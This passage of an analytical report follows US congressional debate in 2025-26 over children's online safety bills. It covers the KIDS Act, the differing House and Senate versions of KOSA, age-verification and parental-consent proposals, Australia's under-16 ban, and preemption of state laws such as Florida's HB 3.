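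Auchincloss filed an amendment to replace James's bill with his own. On 5 March he called the session a "Meta markup", and in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) he accused Meta of using child safety bills to escape lawsuits. The committee approved James's bill by 26 votes to 23, separately from the KIDS Act, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Full Committee Markup Recap*. Meta lobbied for the bill, but this doesn't prove that lobbying decided the vote.

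James's bill also dropped out when Guthrie and Pallone negotiated their compromise in June. This was probably because most Democrats had opposed it in the narrow committee vote, which made it a poor fit for a bipartisan package. Morgan Reed, president of the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, welcomed its "abandonment" (Reed (2026)).

Both ideas remained under consideration outside the package. Senators Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, introduced the *Parents Over Platforms Act* in the Senate. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway* cites reports that the White House was combining James's bill with the Senate KOSA and preemption of state AI laws.

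### The privacy case against age checks

Some critics object to age checks wherever they take place. David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, called them dangerous "at any level of the tech stack" in the group's *Watchdog Sounds Alarm on Reckless ‘Online Safety’ Bills* (2026). A company cannot identify children without checking adults too, so adults may have to give up anonymity to read or speak online, and some may stay silent instead.

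Mortimer applies this argument to James's bill, saying it would make every adult hand over identity documents to download a weather app. This overstates the bill, which expressly does not require government ID. But every adult would need to pass some kind of check, and the alternatives to ID have gaps too. For example, about one in five Americans has no credit card.

Courts have ruled differently on different kinds of age checks. Craig Goldman, a Texas Republican, reminded the subcommittee that the Supreme Court had upheld his state's age verification law for pornography sites. But by March 2026 a court had blocked Texas's app store law, which Auchincloss describes as the state version of James's bill. He says the judge criticized the law for restraining protected speech and for its arbitrary exemptions. An age check on all apps restricts far more lawful speech than one on pornography, so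 James cannot rely on the Supreme Court's decision alone. Fortune (2026) raised the same constitutional doubt about the wider House effort.

The KIDS Act has no app store checks, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that it would lead to age checks anyway. The bill's House KOSA section says that nothing in it should be read to require age verification. Joe Mullin of the EFF calls this disclaimer "hollow" in an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026. The section uses the same "should have known" standard as the chatbot rules, and Mullin expects cautious companies to ask for IDs or scan faces. He adds that age estimation makes mistakes with children and fails more often for people of color, people with disabilities, and trans and nonbinary people.

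The disclaimer and Mullin's prediction can both be right. The disclaimer should help a company that is sued merely for not asking for ID. It would help less if the company had ignored obvious hints about a user's age, and a company that fears such a case may check everyone. The disclaimer also doesn't cover the part of the package based on the SCREEN Act, which requires sites with sexually explicit material to determine whether users are old enough.

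In March, Auchincloss complained that an "actual knowledge" standard would let companies off too easily. The broader June standard protects more children but gives companies a stronger reason to collect data on everyone. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reports that Meta's August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general includes age verification, so some of that collection will happen even without action by Congress.

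### From a ban to parental consent, and back

Houchin's original RESET Act would have barred platforms from letting users they knew to be under 16 create or keep accounts. On 1 September 2026, she offered a replacement text that removed the ban and renamed the bill the GUARDIAN Act. Platforms would need a parent's consent to process the personal data of a child under 16, and would need it again after major design changes. If the parent withdrew consent, the platform would have to close the account and delete the data. The FTC and the states would enforce the rules, which would take effect 18 months after enactment. Companies would have five days to correct a violation.

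Houchin said she still saw "real validity" in a ban but wanted to "legislate where consensus exists". But the subcommittee approved the new version by voice vote over the opposition of its Democrats. Pallone said that it "directly contradicts the bipartisan KIDS Act", which he had helped to negotiate. He may have had parental consent in mind, because Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) noted that the negotiators had removed a requirement for verifiable consent from that package. Houchin described her bill as closing "loopholes" in the House-passed legislation.

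Pallone also repeated his warning about teenagers in unsafe homes, which was a stronger argument against the consent rule than against the original ban. A parent who closed a child's account could download all of the child's data, which Pallone feared would include private conversations. The original ban would have cut an LGBTQ teenager off from support on the platform, but the consent rule could also reveal to her parents what she had said there. Houchin could meet this objection by excluding private messages from the download and still require parental consent.

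Democrats also feared that the bill would lead to more ID checks and face scans. Houchin pointed to the bill's security requirements for data that platforms use to determine age. Those requirements could reduce the damage from a leak, but they don't address the objection that adults should not have to prove their age.

Within two weeks, Houchin and Auchincloss had introduced a new ban, the 16 & Up Social Media Act. It would apply to platforms that use features such as infinite scroll and personalized feeds to hold users' attention, according to her office's release, *Rep. Houchin Introduces 16 & Up Social Media Act*, published by Eagle Country 99.3. These platforms would have to close the accounts of under-16s, delete their data and offer a five-day appeals process. The focus on design may help the bill in court, since its sponsors can argue that it doesn't regulate what people say. Houchin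 said that studies show 16 is "the right line", but the release doesn't name any.

Unlike the RESET Act, the new bill had a Democratic partner. On 9 October, Houchin said that she and Auchincloss wanted a minimum age, along with parental consent for older teenagers, in any final package. The KIDS Act and the Senate KOSA included neither. Roll Call reported that when a reporter asked whether the subject was being negotiated, she replied, "Not to my knowledge".

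The November election made Houchin's task harder. If the bill does not pass by 3 January, she will have to start again in the minority, although Auchincloss will then be in the majority. Meanwhile, Indiana passed a law in 2026 requiring parental consent for under-16s to open social media accounts (Indiana Senate Republicans, *Protecting Kids from Addictive Social Media*, 2026). In Texas, a lawmaker renewed a push to ban under-16s from social media entirely and require age verification, Conroy reported in November (*Texas lawmaker renews push to ban social media use for children*, 2026).

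### Evidence from Australia

Houchin cites Australia as a precedent. Its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025, the day before she called for the same minimum age at the markup. The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. It does not punish children or their parents.

In January 2026, the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that large companies can find and close many underage accounts quickly when they face heavy fines. But Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the total must include many duplicate or unused accounts. The total leaves out children who opened new accounts with false ages and those the platforms never identified.

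The January figure is therefore good evidence that a government can make platforms act, but weak evidence that a ban keeps children off social media. A better test would be the share of under-16s who still use the platforms a year later, including through friends' or relatives' accounts. Houchin's point about borrowed devices is a reason to expect that some do.

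## The House KOSA, state laws and the fate of the package

Senators object most to the part of the KIDS Act called the House KOSA, which shares a name with the Senate's bill but leaves out its duty of care. House members disagreed about whether the package should stop states from passing stricter laws. A compromise in June 2026 largely settled that question in the states' favor, but the two chambers remain divided over the duty of care.

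### How the two versions of KOSA differ

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate KOSA would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" when they create and introduce design features, to prevent and mitigate certain harms to minors. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) lists eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety among those harms. The House KOSA would instead require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, financial harm from deceptive practices, and the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling. The House-passed text in the Congressional Record states that this requirement does not impose a duty of care.

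Suppose a 15-year-old watches a few exercise videos and her app starts recommending extreme diets. Under the Senate KOSA, the company would have to show that it took reasonable care to keep its recommendation system from contributing to eating disorders. Under the House KOSA, the company would not need a policy on eating disorders. It would have to turn personalized recommendations off by default, but she could turn them on. Her parents could see that setting but not change it, because the bill gives control over settings only to parents of children under 13.

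The House KOSA relies mainly on protective defaults. Platforms would also have to limit features that encourage compulsive use, restrict who can contact a minor, and pay for an independent audit every year. In December 2025, Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician, complained that the bill only gave minors the option of limiting compulsive features. The text that the House passed makes the most protective setting the default, which addresses much of her complaint.

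The bills are closer on the knowledge standard. The June text of the House KOSA covers companies that should have known a user was a minor. The Senate KOSA, as introduced in 2025, covers knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Under either test, a court could infer what a company knew from the evidence. The 2025 Senate bill also overrides only state laws that conflict with it and lets states protect minors further, as the House package now does.

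The House and Senate versions of COPPA 2.0, the children's privacy bill, have also become more similar. The House bill originally held small companies to an actual knowledge standard and larger ones to a form of willful disregard, while the Senate version used the "fairly implied" test, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The June package replaced the House's two tiers with "should have known". Guthrie told the House that the package would also require parental consent before companies collect data from children under 14, one year older than under current law, and extend new privacy protections to everyone under 18.

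### The case for one national standard

Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican who sponsored the House COPPA 2.0, made the fullest case for overriding state laws at the December markup. She accepted that states had acted because Congress had not. But their laws differ on who counts as a minor, which platforms they cover, what counts as consent and how companies must handle data. In the transcript published by Hendrix, she says a child's protection "should not depend on their zip code". She added that small companies can least afford to comply with conflicting rules, and that court challenges to state laws delay protection for children.

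Her argument about conflicting rules is strongest for privacy law. If one state requires parental consent until 13 and another until 16, a company has to know where each user lives as well as how old they are, so it may collect more data to comply with privacy laws. Her argument about the courts is weaker. A federal law can face the same First Amendment challenges as a state law, and if it had already displaced the state laws, one successful challenge could leave children in every state without protection.

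### The case for letting states go further

Pallone told the subcommittee that the bills would put a "ceiling" on children's safety when technology was changing quickly and producing new harms. He said the House KOSA and COPPA 2.0 would wipe out state privacy and product liability laws and could prevent parents who had lost children from suing.

Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, objected that COPPA 2.0 would override any state law, rule or standard that "relates to" its provisions. She said this wording could cover general consumer protection law and end lawsuits already under way, and she called it a "Big Tech immunity clause". She also doubted that federal enforcement could replace those lawsuits, arguing that large companies treat FTC fines as a cost of doing business. She said Google had paid a fine under the existing children's privacy law and then been caught again.

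Darren Soto was more open to preemption. He suggested that Congress could justify overriding more state laws if it set a federal duty of care stronger than most states' protections, but that states should be free to add to a federal minimum. This is a sensible way to connect the two disputes, and it shows the weakness in the Republican position in December. Republicans wanted to override state rules through the House KOSA without setting the strong federal duty that might have justified it.

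### Would Florida's law survive?

Soto's example was HB 3, a 2024 Florida law. It bars children under 14 from opening accounts on social media platforms with addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and requires a parent's approval at 14 and 15. Soto feared that the House KOSA and similar bills would override it. That would depend on which version of the package became law.

| Version | Effect on state laws | Would Florida's ban survive? |
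|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | COPPA 2.0 overrides any law that "relates to" its provisions | Probably not |
| March 2026 | The KIDS Act overrides laws that conflict with it | Probably, but companies could challenge it |
| June 2026 | The KIDS Act overrides laws that conflict with it, but keeps stronger protections for minors | Almost certainly |

The December wording would have left Florida in a weak position. Courts have often read "relates to" broadly in other federal laws. COPPA 2.0 regulates the data platforms collect from minors, and a platform cannot run a child's account without collecting data. Florida could have argued that deciding who may open an account is a separate subject, but it would have had to persuade a court to read the clause narrowly.

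The March wording would have helped Florida considerably. The Congressional Research Service explains that a state law conflicts with a federal one if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A platform could obey both Florida's law and the federal one by refusing accounts to children under 14 and applying the federal safeguards to older minors. But it could still argue that Congress wanted parents to supervise children's accounts and that a state ban obstructed this.

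The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents trial lawyers, similarly warned that companies could use the March clause to defeat negligence suits. State negligence law depends on a duty of care, so if a court found that such a duty conflicted with the federal bill, a promise to preserve state tort law would have little effect. Trial lawyers have a financial interest in these suits, but the concern was reasonable, because the March text gave no general protection to stronger state laws.

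The June text fixes this problem. It allows states to enforce any law that gives minors "greater protection", even where the general rule on conflicts might otherwise apply. A platform might argue that excluding children from social media does not protect them, but that argument would be hard to win. The June text would not protect Florida from a First Amendment challenge, but when Soto spoke, an appeals court had allowed the state to enforce its law while such a case continued.

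### The duty of care and free speech

Castor compared social media platforms to toy manufacturers, which must make products safe for children. She argued that without a duty of care, platforms would have little reason to reduce risks before a child was hurt. The main advantage of the Senate's duty of care is that it would also apply to features companies have not yet invented, while a fixed list of settings covers only those Congress already knows about.

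Free-speech critics reply that a general duty would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. On a forum where teenagers with depression support one another, for example, the same post may help one reader and make another feel worse. A company that could be liable for contributing to depression might find it cheaper to remove the whole forum than to judge each post.

The Senate KOSA partly addresses this by applying the duty to design features. That works well for autoplay or infinite scroll, which can keep a teenager online whatever she is watching, but less well for recommendations, because a company has to consider their content to tell whether they are worsening an eating disorder. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have treated some limits on design as raising no speech issue, but may apply a much stricter test to rules that depend on content. The Senate's duty is therefore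 more likely to survive in court when regulators apply it to autoplay than to recommendations.

Leaving out the duty of care has not satisfied the critics either. According to Roll Call, Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, responded to the House bill by saying that some people will misuse any means of communication, including mail and telephones. She wants the government to pursue those people and not regulate how the service is designed. But her comparison is a weak defense of recommendation systems, because a telephone company does not choose a teenager's next call to keep them on the line.

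Zach Lilly of NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the House bill a "real effort to improve" on the Senate's but thought it had the same constitutional flaw. The House text contains some protections for speech. It would not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for content, and it would bar officials from enforcing the law on the basis of a viewpoint that the First Amendment protects.

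### Houchin's own position

On 11 December 2025, Houchin voted for the House KOSA, which the subcommittee approved 13–10, and for COPPA 2.0, which it approved 14–10. She did not speak on either bill. She promised that day to preserve state consumer protection and common law claims, but she was discussing only her SAFE Bots Act. She said its new language would follow "existing bipartisan models". Pallone and Castor thought the two bills she voted for would eliminate such claims.

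Neither Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* nor Lima-Strong's coverage of the March markup mentions Houchin. She voted for the KIDS Act on 29 June, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record.

In December Houchin supported bills that would have overridden many state laws, and in June she supported one that lets states go further. These votes do not show a general position on preemption. She was probably willing to accept whatever terms the committee's leaders could agree on. The June terms suit her other goals better, because the December wording of COPPA 2.0 would have threatened Indiana's new parental consent law for the same reasons it would have threatened Florida's.

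She has also voted twice for a House KOSA without a duty of care, but those votes do not show that she opposes one in principle.

### From a party-line vote to a bipartisan bill

On 5 March 2026 the full committee approved the KIDS Act by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat voting against it. Guthrie said the failure to reach a bipartisan agreement "cannot be an excuse for inaction". Pallone said the bills would make children less safe.

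Guthrie removed COPPA 2.0 from the agenda that day so that negotiations could continue. While the committee was still meeting, the Senate passed its own version of COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent. Lima-Strong called this a "tacit rebuke" to the House. The Senate's passage of the bill also strengthened the Democrats' negotiating position, because they could now point to a privacy bill that no senator had blocked.

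Guthrie and Pallone announced their agreement on 22 June. It added COPPA 2.0 and new rules for data brokers to the March package (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Chairman Guthrie and Ranking Member Pallone Announce Agreement on Bipartisan Kids’ Safety*, 2026). Pallone also won the change on state laws, while Guthrie kept the duty of care out. Pallone's original bill would have stopped data brokers from selling minors' data, but the agreement only requires brokers that sell it to register with the FTC, which may charge them at least $22,500 a year.

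The negotiators revised the text again on Friday, 26 June, and the House voted the following Monday, which left members little time to study it. One late change strengthened the bill by removing a clause that let platforms consider technical feasibility when writing their policies. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the House to wait. She said she had not understood the bill until she analyzed it herself. But 15 children's and medical groups wrote to the committee's leaders in support of the bill.

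The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. Its leaders used suspension of the rules, so the bill needed two-thirds of the members voting, or 256. Republicans supported it by 162 to 32, while Democrats split 104 to 85, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for LEGISLATIVE DAY OF JUNE 29, 2026* (2026).

The agreement won over many of the subcommittee's critics. Castor, Soto, Schrier, Trahan and Schakowsky voted for the bill, although Yvette Clarke voted against it. Lee also voted for it, even though it dropped the single national standard she had argued for. The subcommittee's Republican vice chairman, Russ Fulcher of Idaho, voted no.

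### Would the House bill end lawsuits against platforms?

Cantwell said that someone had gone to the House to "sneak language in" that would get lawsuits against platforms thrown out, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Social media companies had recently lost cases in New Mexico and California. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, also said that the bill would shield companies facing such suits.

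The House-passed text gives little support to this accusation, as it expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law. Pallone told the House that the negotiators had written it so that pending lawsuits could continue and states could pass their own duty-of-care laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the preemption clause "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*.

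Companies might still argue to a jury that they acted reasonably because they followed the federal rules. That could make some cases harder for plaintiffs to win, but it would not get the cases thrown out.

### The Senate's response

Opponents in the Senate criticized the bill before the House voted. Richard Blumenthal called the revised version "dead in the Senate" on the day Guthrie and Pallone announced it, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Marsha Blackburn said that without a duty of care, technology companies would keep putting profit before children's safety.

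Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate KOSA on 5 August. Shortly before the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and blocked the request.

The bill had 76 co-sponsors in June, enough to pass it through the slower procedure despite Paul's objection if Senate leaders made time for a vote. The House would then have to accept a duty of care, which members of both chambers describe as a red line.

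State laws could also become a problem again. Blackburn had been working on the White House plan to combine the Senate KOSA with a property right in a person's voice and likeness and preemption of some state AI laws. The House agreement leaves out AI preemption, which Politico calls a major priority for Silicon Valley. If the Senate's preemption clause covered state rules on chatbots for children, it could undo part of what Pallone had negotiated.

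Houchin told reporters on 9 October that staff from the House committee had met their Senate counterparts on several issues. She guessed that children's online safety was "probably one of them", Roll Call reported. By 6 December, congressional leaders had announced no agreement, and neither chamber had passed the other's version of KOSA.
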